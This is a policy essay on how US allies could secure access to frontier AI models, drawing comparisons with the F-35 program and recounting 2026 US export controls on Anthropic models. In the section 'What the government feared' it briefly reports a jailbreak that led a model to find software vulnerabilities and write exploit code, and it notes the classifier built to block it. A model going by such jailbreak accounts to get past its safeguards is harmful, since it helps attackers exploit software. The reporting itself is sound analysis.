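The founders treated these terms as temporary and agreed to negotiate new ones, which took effect in 1973 and capped the American share at 40 percent. Washington accepted this because it cared most about the early decisions, and everyone expected its technological lead to shrink. An AI lead might grow instead, and Forethought acknowledges that this might make Washington less willing to give up influence later. Intelsat was also mainly a commercial system, while militaries built their own. Even so, ITAR made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from military satellite programs.

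Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) drafts a treaty based on this history. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would agree to stop training frontier models outside the project, which would own the models it trained.

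The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15 percent. Countries that followed the rules would receive 10 percent, and the project would sell the remaining 23 percent. Votes would be proportional to equity, so the United States could decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

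The draft treaty leaves out the rule about founders and requires only two-thirds of the votes for major decisions. Companies could buy equity but not vote, so if they bought the whole 23 percent and the treaty counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, just over two-thirds, and could make those decisions alone. Forethought calls the plan a work in progress and expects many details to be wrong, but an ally should insist that the treaty include the founders' rule.

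The founders would also share control of the model's weights. The project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, and decrypting them would require six founders to agree. Engineers can already split a decryption key into nine pieces so that any six rebuild it while five reveal nothing. But chips need the decrypted weights to answer a request, so once the founders had decrypted them, whoever controlled the data center might be able to copy them. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States.

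Leaders of every founding state would also have access to kill switches for the data centers, so that they could stop the US government from seizing the project. This would give allies the kind of control that F-35 partners feared the United States had over their jets. New Zealand, for example, might be able to shut down computers in Texas, which the US government would probably resist. The draft has no withdrawal clause, so it does not specify what a departing state could take with it.

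*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, from the University of Oxford's AI governance initiative, proposes building frontier AI without the United States. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) argue that a country importing American or Chinese models risks data theft, worse service and a complete cutoff, while a country that avoids them will fall behind. They want states with substantial research talent and computing power, mostly in Europe, to pool these resources. They leave voting rules to the founders, who would also decide whether to license the models, host them centrally or release them openly. The blueprint sets no terms for leaving.

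Abecassis and colleagues expect members with different interests to find it hard to withhold the technology from one another. That is more plausible for a project with no dominant member than for the F-35 program, where one state had the main assembly line and could expel a partner. The project would still need American chips, so the United States could put pressure on it from outside.

Estimates of the cost vary widely. The Oxford blueprint projects that in 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the computers for it $20.6 billion, though leading companies may need several of each. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, estimates in *The Moonshot* (2026) that allies would need about $500 billion over four years to reach the frontier on their own. The largest item is $275 billion to $300 billion for about 3 million advanced chips and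 the data centers to hold them. Salaries and buyouts would take another $65 billion, and about $80 billion would go toward keeping the support of voters and industries.

Leicht calls these numbers rough, but they are a more realistic budget for a whole laboratory than the Oxford figures, because researchers need computing power for experiments and coding agents as well as for the final training run. The total is modest by American standards. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that five American technology companies expected to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026.

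Leicht wants each member to commit its money irrevocably, so that Washington can't easily lure members away with separate deals. States outside the core coalition could buy guaranteed access at a tier below the members, without full voting rights. Leicht does not expect governments to do any of this.

| Proposal | Who decides | Who holds the weights | What a state keeps if it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
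| Belfield | the United States, after consulting allies | the partnership, or licensed bodies in each country | not specified |
| Forethought | members by weighted vote, with 52 percent for the United States | the project, with encrypted parts split among founders | no withdrawal clause |
| Abecassis and colleagues | founders choose the rules | founders choose, with licensing as the working assumption | not specified |
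| Leicht | a company-like laboratory that answers to member governments | the publicly owned laboratory | it loses its money |

### What the host could share while keeping the weights

American companies can already share a model with allies in several ways without handing over its weights, so allies don't have to wait for a joint project.

Hosted access is the simplest arrangement. An ally gets the newest model without buying chips or protecting the weights from spies. But the host can normally read what the ally sends, so a defense ministry that asked about a weakness in its air defenses would reveal it to the host. The host can also slow the service, substitute a weaker model or end access altogether. The weights stay with the host, but some of the model's abilities can still leak if a customer collects many of its answers and trains another model to imitate them, a technique called *distillation*.

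Leicht's *Import Imperatives* distinguishes three dangers for a country that relies on hosted models. A supplier might raise its prices, which the country can guard against by building systems that can switch between suppliers. It might reduce the country's supply when computing power runs short, so Leicht recommends spreading contracts across several companies and locations. Or it might cut the country off completely. To prepare for that, Leicht recommends running the most sensitive applications in secure domestic data centers and keeping a weaker model from a dependable ally as a fallback. Standard business contracts offer little protection against these dangers because AI companies still change their prices and products often, so Leicht argues that governments should negotiate national agreements.

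*Customization* lets an ally adapt a hosted model by writing standing instructions, connecting the model to the ally's own documents and software, or *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on examples. A navy could fine-tune a model on its own sonar recordings, for instance. According to Lawfare, a national security publication, the current American approach lets partners decide how to configure AI systems and what rules govern their use, while the chips, models and cloud services remain largely American.

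The host still controls the underlying model, and the ally's adjustments are of little use without that model. The host may also see the ally's examples unless the ally encrypts them. A model trained on secret recordings might later reveal some of them in its answers. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards, which is a risk for the host.

Sofi (2026) argues in *Washington Built the AI Infrastructure AUKUS Needs* that any model an ally trains on its own secret data should belong to that ally. If Australia used American supercomputers to train a model on submarine data, Australia would decide who could receive it, and technical safeguards would prevent the United States from using it unilaterally. Ownership would be easier to enforce for a model that Australia trained from scratch than for one that depended on an American company's weights.

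*Joint testing* would let allied staff examine a model before its release. The ally would learn what the model can do and where it fails, and could prepare its defenses before criminals had the same tool. The host would control how much the testers saw and could infer from their questions what the ally feared. Testers might find ways around the safeguards, and those methods could leak. Belfield thinks testers might need the weights, which would make a leak much more serious.

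An ally can also seek *reserved computing capacity*, a guaranteed share of the computers that run or train models. Sofi wants Australia and Britain to have reserved capacity on American government supercomputers. In December 2025 the US Department of Energy announced agreements with 24 organizations, all American, to work on its new AI platform. The order creating the program refers vaguely to exploring collaboration with foreign partners "to the extent appropriate". Britain received a similar promise about F-35 technology in 2001 and spent years trying to establish what it meant.

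In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, Leicht instead proposed a trade in which allies would host data centers for American AI companies, and the companies would promise to release models there on the same terms as in the United States. An ally that could connect data centers to the grid quickly would have something valuable to offer. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a one-year delay would cost the owner of a typical 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over the center's lifetime.

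The interviewer, Tom Reed, objected that a company could not keep its promise if Washington ordered it to stop. Leicht agreed that the promise would not secure access to models that Washington restricted for security reasons. For those, allies would also need to meet shared security standards. But the company would have a strong commercial reason to lobby for an exception. If the ally lost access to the model, it would still have the building and the power supply. Whether it could use the chips for another model would depend on who owned them. The risk of leaks depends on whether the local data center holds the weights or only does other work.

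### Sealed copies on allied soil

An American company could also put an encrypted copy of its model in an allied country. It would use *confidential computing*, in which a processor decrypts data only inside a protected area that the machine's operator can't read. The processor first sends the company's server proof of what hardware and software it is running. If they match an approved list, the server sends the decryption key, the processor unlocks the weights, and local users can send requests.

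The same method can protect the ally's data. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) says that American cloud companies have mature tools that let governments train, tune and query models without revealing the data to the cloud provider. A well-designed system could therefore hide the weights from the ally and the ally's requests from the Americans. The host might still see how much the ally used the model and when.

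How long the key lasted would largely determine how independent the ally was. If the processor needed a new key every hour, Washington could stop the model within the hour, so the ally would gain privacy but little security of supply. If the key never expired, the ally could use the model for years, but it could also spend those years trying to break the protection. A three-month key might be a reasonable compromise, since it would give the ally time to negotiate or move to another model.

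Jang warns in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that foreign data centers expose model weights to local employees, operators and governments, and that the whole network is only as secure as its least secure site. One successful attack could expose the entire model. American companies might therefore limit sealed copies to a few allies or to older models.

Companies already sell many such products as "sovereign" AI. According to Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, the products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI give countries more control over data and computers, but often change how those countries depend on the companies rather than ending the dependence.

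### How well the aircraft's layers match

F-35 partners received some layers of the aircraft and not others, and an AI system can be divided in roughly the same way.

| F-35 | Closest AI counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | training code, training data and weights | weights work as they are, without a factory |
| Compiled software on the jet | sealed copy on allied soil | the copy may need regular new keys |
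| Mission data file | instructions, documents and fine-tuning | fine-tuning changes the model itself |
| Reprogramming laboratory | secure site for customization and testing | the site could be in the ally's own country |
| Israel's added software | the ally's own programs connected to the model | ordinary customers can build these too |
| Data sent through ALIS | requests, answers and usage records | requests can reveal plans directly |
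| Spare parts | reserved computing capacity | nobody can stockpile it |

Mission data is the F-35's closest parallel to fine-tuning. In both cases the ally adapts a system that it can't rebuild, and a new version from the supplier may force it to redo the work. An ally that has fine-tuned a model may have to repeat the training and testing when the provider retires that model, and this could happen much more often than updates to the F-35's core software.

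Hosted access has no good counterpart among the layers, because F-35 buyers receive the aircraft, whereas an ally with hosted access would only send requests to a system that stays with its provider.

The F-35 is a weaker comparison when it comes to theft. A spy who stole the jet's source code would learn a great deal about it but would still need engines, stealth coatings and a factory to build one, whereas a spy who stole a model's weights could copy them at almost no cost and run them on rented computers. The United States therefore has a stronger security reason to withhold weights than it had to withhold source code, and each additional country that held the weights would add to the risk.

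Washington can also withdraw AI much faster than F-35 support. Most ways of withholding that support would leave a country able to fight for at least days or weeks, while access to a hosted AI model can end within minutes of an order. In June 2026 Washington blocked a leading Anthropic model, then two weeks later allowed some "trusted partners" to have it, according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). An ally would need a working fallback before a dispute began.

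New AI models arrive within months, while F-35 software updates can take years, so an ally with an old model would fall behind sooner than one with an old jet. Leicht expects a new frontier model to be useful as a frontier model for only about three months. But this rapid turnover may make sharing easier, because a stolen model loses some of its value as better ones appear. Washington might agree to place last year's model in allied countries even if it refused to send this year's. A model that could help someone build a weapon, though, would remain dangerous even when it was old.

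The F-35 is a military aircraft, but hospitals, banks, tax offices and software companies can all use the same AI model. A cutoff could therefore disrupt much of a country's economy, not just its air force. The model's many uses also make it difficult to agree on what an ally may do with it. The F-35 partners could discuss upgrades one weapon at a time, but nobody can list every task a country might use a language model for.

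Private companies own the leading American AI models and built them largely with private money, whereas the Pentagon paid for most of the F-35's development and could have bought more rights from Lockheed Martin. An ally may therefore need promises from both the company and the US government. Britain's technology agreement with the United States ran into trouble with both. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that American officials brought food standards into the talks in December 2025, and that OpenAI then pulled back from its planned British data center, citing copyright rules and energy prices.

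One advantage of private ownership is that allies can switch suppliers if one raises its prices, because several American companies offer frontier models, whereas every F-35 depends on Lockheed Martin. Switching wouldn't protect an ally from a US government order that applied to all of those companies.

### Before paying $50 billion

Leicht estimates that a project without the United States would cost $500 billion, which is also a plausible total for a partnership like Belfield's. If Washington created such a partnership and asked an ally to pay 10 percent of the cost, the ally's share would be $50 billion, about 24 times what Britain agreed to contribute to the F-35's development, not adjusted for inflation.

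The ally should compare this with what else the money could buy. By Leicht's figures, $50 billion would buy roughly 500,000 chips and a gigawatt of data center capacity. Leicht thinks a country that could host that much capacity quickly might get guaranteed commercial access in exchange, perhaps with American companies paying for the construction. The ally should therefore want far more than ordinary hosted access for its $50 billion.

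The F-35 disputes suggest that it should settle ten rights in writing before it pays:

1. **Access to named models.** Britain accepted a promise of "appropriate" sharing and then argued about its meaning. The agreement should say whether the ally gets each model on the same day as American companies, and whether it also gets models that only the US government can use.
2. **A copy at home.** Turkey's jets were still in the United States when Washington expelled it. The ally should get a sealed copy, with a fixed period during which it works without a new key.
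3. **Changes to the model.** Britain wanted to upgrade its jets "without recourse to others" but had to send requests through the program. The ally should know which changes it can make itself and how soon the developer must make the others.
4. **Ownership of its own work.** The ally should own its training data and customizations, and the developer should help move them to each new model.
5. **Control of outgoing data.** F-35 partners raised concerns about ALIS in 2013 and did not have a filter until about 2019. The ally should have one before it sends its first request, along with the right to inspect the filter's code.
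6. **Test results and bad news.** Britain had no access to GAO's 2026 report on the F-35. The ally should receive safety tests, incident reports and audits even when they embarrass the project.
7. **A share of scarce capacity.** A partner whose spare parts arrive late can't easily tell a shortage from political pressure. A fixed percentage of the computing power, with published records of how the project allocates it, would make pressure easier to detect.
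8. **Permission from the owners.** Partners needed American approval for exports and often the contractor's consent as well. The developer should sign the agreement, and Washington should approve the exports for its full term.
9. **A limit on costs.** Washington could not raise an F-35 partner's development contribution without its consent. The ally should ask for the same protection.
10. **Rules for removal and exit.** Turkey argued that the F-35 memorandum did not allow its expulsion, but had no effective way to enforce its view. The agreement should list the grounds for removal and provide for notice, a refund and a period of continued access, with an outside arbitrator to settle disputes.

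The limit on costs could save a state tens of billions of dollars. The F-35's estimated development cost rose by 56 percent, and the same increase would raise the cost of a $500 billion project to about $780 billion. Without a limit, a state responsible for 10 percent of the cost would owe another $28 billion. With one, it would still pay $50 billion, but its share of the total would fall to 6.4 percent, so it should also make sure that its votes and computing capacity were not reduced to match.

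Washington would probably accept some of these rights more readily than others. It would lose little by sharing test results or letting an ally filter its data. The ally would find it much harder to get a sealed copy of the newest model or an outside arbitrator with power over American security decisions. If Washington refused both, the ally would have little more than a promise of hosted access, and it should pay much less.

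The ally's best protection may be the timing of its payments. F-35 partners had the most influence before they signed. Britain used that influence in 2006, but the public terms it got weren't specific enough. An ally could pay $5 billion for the pilot and the rest in installments, each due only after the project delivers the promised access. Leicht recommends the opposite for an allied project without the United States, where the main danger is that a member will leave. In an American-led project, the ally has more reason to worry that the host won't deliver.

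An escrow account could deal with both dangers. The ally would deposit the full $50 billion at the start and could not withdraw it at will. A neutral bank would release each installment once the project had met its obligations. The bank would have to be outside the United States, since an American court or president might otherwise be able to freeze the money during a dispute.

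## June to December 2026: American limits on allied access to AI models

No ally had secured rights like these when Washington first cut off foreign access to leading AI models, on June 12, 2026.

The trouble began in April, when Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* says Anthropic thought the model was too good at finding software vulnerabilities to release to everyone. The company gave it to selected organizations through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own systems before attackers had a similar tool. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that only a few foreign governments, including Britain's, could evaluate the model at first, and that EU institutions openly demanded access.

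Anthropic announced on June 2 that it would expand the program. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reports that the expansion covers 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that the White House published an executive order the same day, under which developers would voluntarily offer the US government their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners". The threshold for deciding which models the order covers is classified.

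A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

### Eighteen days in June

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. It barred every foreign national from both models, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had less than 90 minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*.

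A bank in London, a Canadian student in Boston and a German engineer on Anthropic's staff would all have lost permission to use the two models at the same moment. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept working.

Two weeks later, on June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the restriction on Mythos 5. Anthropic described the approved group as American organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure, so a German power company would still have had no access. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day.

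Allies regained only some of their access. Commerce no longer required a license for Mythos 5, but Anthropic still restricted the model to vetted partners and at first restored it only to American organizations (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The company was still coordinating with the government on when Glasswing's international partners could have it. A foreign partner could therefore be waiting for Washington's agreement even though no export rule now required that agreement.

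### The legal basis

The order came under Commerce's Export Administration Regulations, which cover *dual-use* items, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. The F-35 comes under ITAR, which covers arms, so the ITAR exemption for Britain and Australia did not apply to the order.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a license for particular exports. Lawfare explains that such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that normally comes before a new regulation. Commerce had often sent such letters to chip companies about specific customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented, because it applied to all foreigners everywhere. It could reach foreigners inside the United States because the regulations treat giving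 them controlled technology as an export to their home countries.

The law firm Mayer Brown found two grounds in the letter. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation about the risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies several problems with using them this way:

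- Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. A rule from January 2025, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, covered model weights.
- Someone who uses Fable 5 over a network never receives the weights. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power.
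- A rule about Chinese and Russian intelligence services is an odd basis for requiring a license for, say, a Danish hospital.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested getting around the second problem by treating the model's answers as the exported technology. An essay in the Harvard Law Review replies that the letter named the models, not their answers, and did not identify any controlled item the answers would help someone make.

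An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew the controls early in the case, so a court may never rule on whether the department had the power to impose them, and a later administration could try again.

The decision also involved few people. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. The State Department, where allies would normally complain, had no formal chance to object beforehand.

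### What the government feared

Lutnick's letter cited national security but did not mention cybersecurity. Anthropic worked out from conversations with officials that they were concerned about a *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests so that a model ignores its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found one that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

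Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed the reason for it. It gave the same tasks to other models and reported that all of them, even its own small and much older Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. The company argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that no developer could release anything new if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a law with a fair and transparent process.

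Comparing Fable 5 with other models was the right test, even though Anthropic was defending its own product. If a foreign spy could get the same code from a model that was already available, taking Fable 5 away from allied hospitals and banks did little for American security. The administration blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", according to a headline in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Officials might reply that one jailbreak suggested there could be worse ones, but they published no evidence of any.

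The company also trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests, and reported that it blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before, so the settlement slightly inconvenienced users everywhere.

### The power Washington kept

Lutnick attached conditions when he lifted the controls. In *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Sobhan (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to report malicious activity to the government, and to work with it on protocols for future models. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the restrictions back if Anthropic broke its promises or if circumstances changed. The second ground is so broad that an ally could not make sure it was never used.

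The title of Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) describes the arrangement well. Anthropic also promised Washington earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help government testers, and computing power for their research. It made these promises only to the US government, so an ally would have to negotiate similar access separately.

### GPT-5.6 and the list of trusted partners

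OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, went through a milder version of this. On June 26 it released its GPT-5.6 models only to a few "trusted partners" and told the government who they were, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*. Bloomberg put the number of partners at 20, according to The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet*. OpenAI did this at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the process was not quite "optimal".

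The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, then ran more tests. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The government approved the release, and GPT-5.6 became publicly available on July 9. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* adds that OpenAI had begun expanding the preview worldwide just before the public release.

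Allied users therefore waited about two weeks, as did nearly all Americans. A delay that short does an ally little harm by itself. The government's method matters more, because it obtained the delay with a request, which leaves no legal order to challenge in court.

Before the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI chose who got early access to their models. In July CNBC reported that the White House had begun to decide this instead. A White House official responded that the White House does not approve releases by private companies, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Both accounts could be true, because a government can choose who gets a model early without formally approving its release.

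Nobody outside the government could easily find out how to get on the list. The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. That month, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described trusted partner status as one of the most sought-after things in corporate America, although companies did not know the rules for getting it. In the F-35 program, by contrast, Norway could find out what a Level III partnership cost and included, even if it disliked the terms.

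### Britain, the EU and the rest of NATO

Britain started with the best access of any ally. Its AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, tests leading models before release under voluntary arrangements with their developers. It had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch.

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the UK AI Security Institute new models until American officials had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1. An American official explained the request by saying "Because they're American companies", and also said the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners.

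The first reason has some merit, because a model that can find unknown flaws in American government networks is dangerous in the wrong hands. But Britain's testers had been finding weaknesses in these models for years, so delaying the testers also delayed useful warnings to the companies and to Washington.

The institute was testing new American models again by December. Its report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) includes results from a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, and the institute published tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on December 1. The White House's request may still have stood, with American testers going first. Testing shows British officials what Mythos can do, but it doesn't let a British water company use the model to repair its software.

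The European Union started with less access. On July 1 Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said the EU looked forward to "intensifying" its talks with Anthropic about joining Glasswing. He said the EU could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. An EU delegation was in the United States to arrange a wider technology dialogue on frontier models, chips and cybersecurity. Regnier added that EU law was "not up for negotiation".

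RUSI explains that that law lets the EU's AI Office demand access to general-purpose models to evaluate them, under published rules. Britain has no such power. But companies are wary of letting a regulator examine their models, and a right to inspect Mythos would not give European banks a right to use it.

The EU may also have given up some leverage. During the June cutoff, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supply chains for AI and critical minerals. Washington wanted their cooperation, but Axios mentions no promise of access to models in return.

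Other NATO members tried to raise the subject at summits, with little success. European leaders met President Trump and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the G7 in June but did not discuss the directive, according to RUSI. Officials expected access to come up mainly in private conversations at the NATO summit in Ankara on July 7 and 8. Helen Popp, Estonia's ambassador for cyber affairs, said NATO had to adapt to AI and that allies could use every capability available to their adversaries if they moved first.

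Australia had a closer defense relationship with Washington than most of these countries, but the June directive treated Australians like any other foreigners. Sofi's proposal for reserved time on American government supercomputers under AUKUS would give Australia a firmer claim, mainly to computing power rather than to commercial models such as Mythos.

### Four responses and when each makes sense

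Governments have four main options. They can negotiate a place in the tiers, trade computing capacity for guaranteed access, build a frontier model together, or rely on *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download.

Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment study, that the right strategy depends partly on how fast the best models improve and on the size of the "frontier premium", their term for the gap between the best models and open or cheap alternatives. They say nobody can yet predict either, and they combine the two into four scenarios, named Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

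In Chokepoint World, AI progresses quickly and a few companies are far ahead, with systems that nobody else can copy. The United States keeps its lead in chips. American security agencies push to restrict the best models because they have become powerful weapons. Allies lobby for special access, perhaps for their government agencies, but the public everywhere loses access to the most capable systems. Phillips-Robins and colleagues see the June restrictions as an early sign of this world.

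A government can use the same two variables to compare its four options:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | run open-weight models and concentrate on using them well | negotiate tiers, or build jointly while there is time to catch up |
| **Fast progress** | run open-weight models and replace them often | trade computing capacity or other scarce supplies for access |

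Negotiated tiers of access work only if the restricted models are far enough ahead of the alternatives to be worth bargaining for, and if progress is slow enough for the agreement to stay relevant. Chatham House suggests that countries offer AI companies specialized capabilities in exchange for long-term access, or commit fully to either the American or the Chinese system in return for guarantees. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should help design the controls instead of having them imposed. That would be better than a secret list. But a country that negotiated access to Mythos 5 in July would have been two versions behind by mid-November, unless its agreement also covered later models.

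**Trading computing capacity for access** makes most sense when the gap is large and growing, because the country then needs the newest model and can offer something the companies are short of. Forethought recommends building secure data centers for American companies, which would also strengthen them in disputes with their own government. It adds that countries could buy shares in the companies and use frontier AI so widely that cutting them off would lose the companies a lot of money.

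The competition economist Cristina Caffarra (2026) argues in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* that this is a trap, because Europe would grant permits, energy subsidies and tax breaks and end up more dependent than before.

The events of June support part of that criticism. Anthropic turned its models off everywhere within hours, and it would have had to do the same in a data center in Norway. Hosting might still have helped over a longer period, as Leicht expects, by giving the company a reason to lobby for an exception. Caffarra's objection therefore applies most to a deal that gives the host only a promise, and less to one that lets the host take over the chips when access ends.

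**Joint development** is most attractive when the gap is large and progress is fast, because allies then badly need their own model. It is also least likely to work then, because the leaders keep advancing while the allies build. If progress were slower, the $500 billion over four years that Leicht estimates might buy a model that was still competitive at the end. Brookings argues that middle powers can't match the United States or China individually but can preserve real freedom of choice together. Some of the activity so far has been national. RUSI reports that a British coalition including BAE Systems plans to design the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model".

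*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026), published in February, argued that middle powers should concentrate on using frontier AI in their governments and economies. That is still good advice for a country with reliable access or a decent substitute. A hospital system built around one American model would have faced disruption on the weekend of June 13.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues find one strategy that helps in almost every scenario, which is to control something that the AI supply chain can't do without. The Dutch already do this with their chipmaking machines. Most countries have no equivalent and would need years to develop one.

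### A gap of about three months

Open-weight models matter because nobody can switch off a copy that a country runs on its own computers. They also give users more control than the F-35 does, because users can modify them freely.

Open-weight models are also close to the best models on sale. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculates from benchmark scores that on December 3 the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. If Washington cut off a country's access to American models, the country would lose a few months of progress, which it could tolerate for ordinary work such as translating documents or writing routine software.

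Anthropic's own tests support this, because they showed that Kimi K2.7, an earlier model from the same Chinese family, could also find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and write the exploit. For those tasks, the June order withheld only capabilities that foreigners could get elsewhere.

But the three-month figure understates the effect of exclusion, because Raschka compares open models with closed models that the public can use. Mythos 5.1 went only to selected American organizations. An ally must therefore be more than three months behind the best-equipped American users whenever Washington or a company holds back the strongest models.

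The gap is also wider in cybersecurity, the field that prompted the restrictions. Epoch AI, a research group, put it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). Suppose American banks receive a model in January that can find a new kind of flaw, and an open-weight model reaches the same level in August. The American banks have had seven months to make repairs, while allied banks get the tool on the same day as criminals. A short gap does not help the allied banks much, because they needed time to make repairs before criminals had the tool.

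A country that relies on open weights also depends on companies continuing to publish them. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and Raschka puts the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind the frontier. A Chinese company can't take back a model that Estonia has already downloaded, but it can stop releasing new ones. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* raises this possibility in its title. A country that lost its supply would have no contract to enforce, and models are improving so quickly that it would fall behind within a year.

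American restrictions may therefore help China. Williams (2026) warns in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the American strategy of relying on frontier models could be losing to a cheaper, open alternative. RUSI notes that Singapore's national AI program already builds on Qwen, a Chinese model. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the White House's August plan exempted open models from the new vetting. The White House seems to have seen some value in keeping them easy to release.

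On Carnegie's two variables, progress at the end of 2026 is fast and the size of the gap depends on the task. Open-weight models are a good substitute for office work when allies are denied access to American models. For cyber defense, allies are much closer to Chokepoint World, and a downloaded model is a fallback that does not replace access to Mythos.

### Would written terms have bound Washington?

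Allied governments had fewer protections in June 2026 than F-35 partners. They had paid no agreed contribution toward the models, held no partner level, and had signed no memorandum about access. They also got no warning, while even Turkey had about three months between the first halt in deliveries and its removal from the F-35 program. Turkey had provoked Washington, whereas the allies lost access to Fable 5 because of a dispute over an American company's safeguards.

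A memorandum like the F-35's would probably not have stopped Lutnick from imposing the license requirement. Commerce acted under a statute that let it do so the same evening, and a Pentagon promise to an ally does not change Commerce's powers under that statute. Turkey had also signed the F-35 memorandum, and the United States still removed it from the program in 2019.

A contract with Anthropic would have been weaker still, because the company had to obey the order whatever it had promised its customers. Microsoft has pledged to go to court if any government orders it to suspend its services in Europe. The pledge is useful, but a lawsuit over the June order would probably have lasted longer than the order did.

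A law or regulation exempting named countries from controls on AI models could give allies more protection. Commerce would then have to publicly override a published rule, rather than fill a gap in the rules with a private letter, though it could presumably still do so in an emergency. Such exemptions are also slow to get. Britain waited 24 years for one from ITAR.

Weaker terms might have helped in a more practical way. On June 26, Commerce used a list of approved organizations to exempt them and their foreign employees in a single letter. If allied governments had agreed on such a list beforehand, with accounts verified by Anthropic, officials could have exempted those users on June 12. A duty to consult would at least have made officials in Washington consider the allies before the letter went out.

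But verified accounts could also make the next cutoff last longer. Anthropic had to turn Fable 5 off for Americans too because it could not tell which users were foreign, and this gave both the company and the administration a strong reason to settle quickly. If AI companies learn to check nationality reliably, Washington will be able to exclude foreigners without inconveniencing American voters, and will be under much less pressure to restore access after 18 days.
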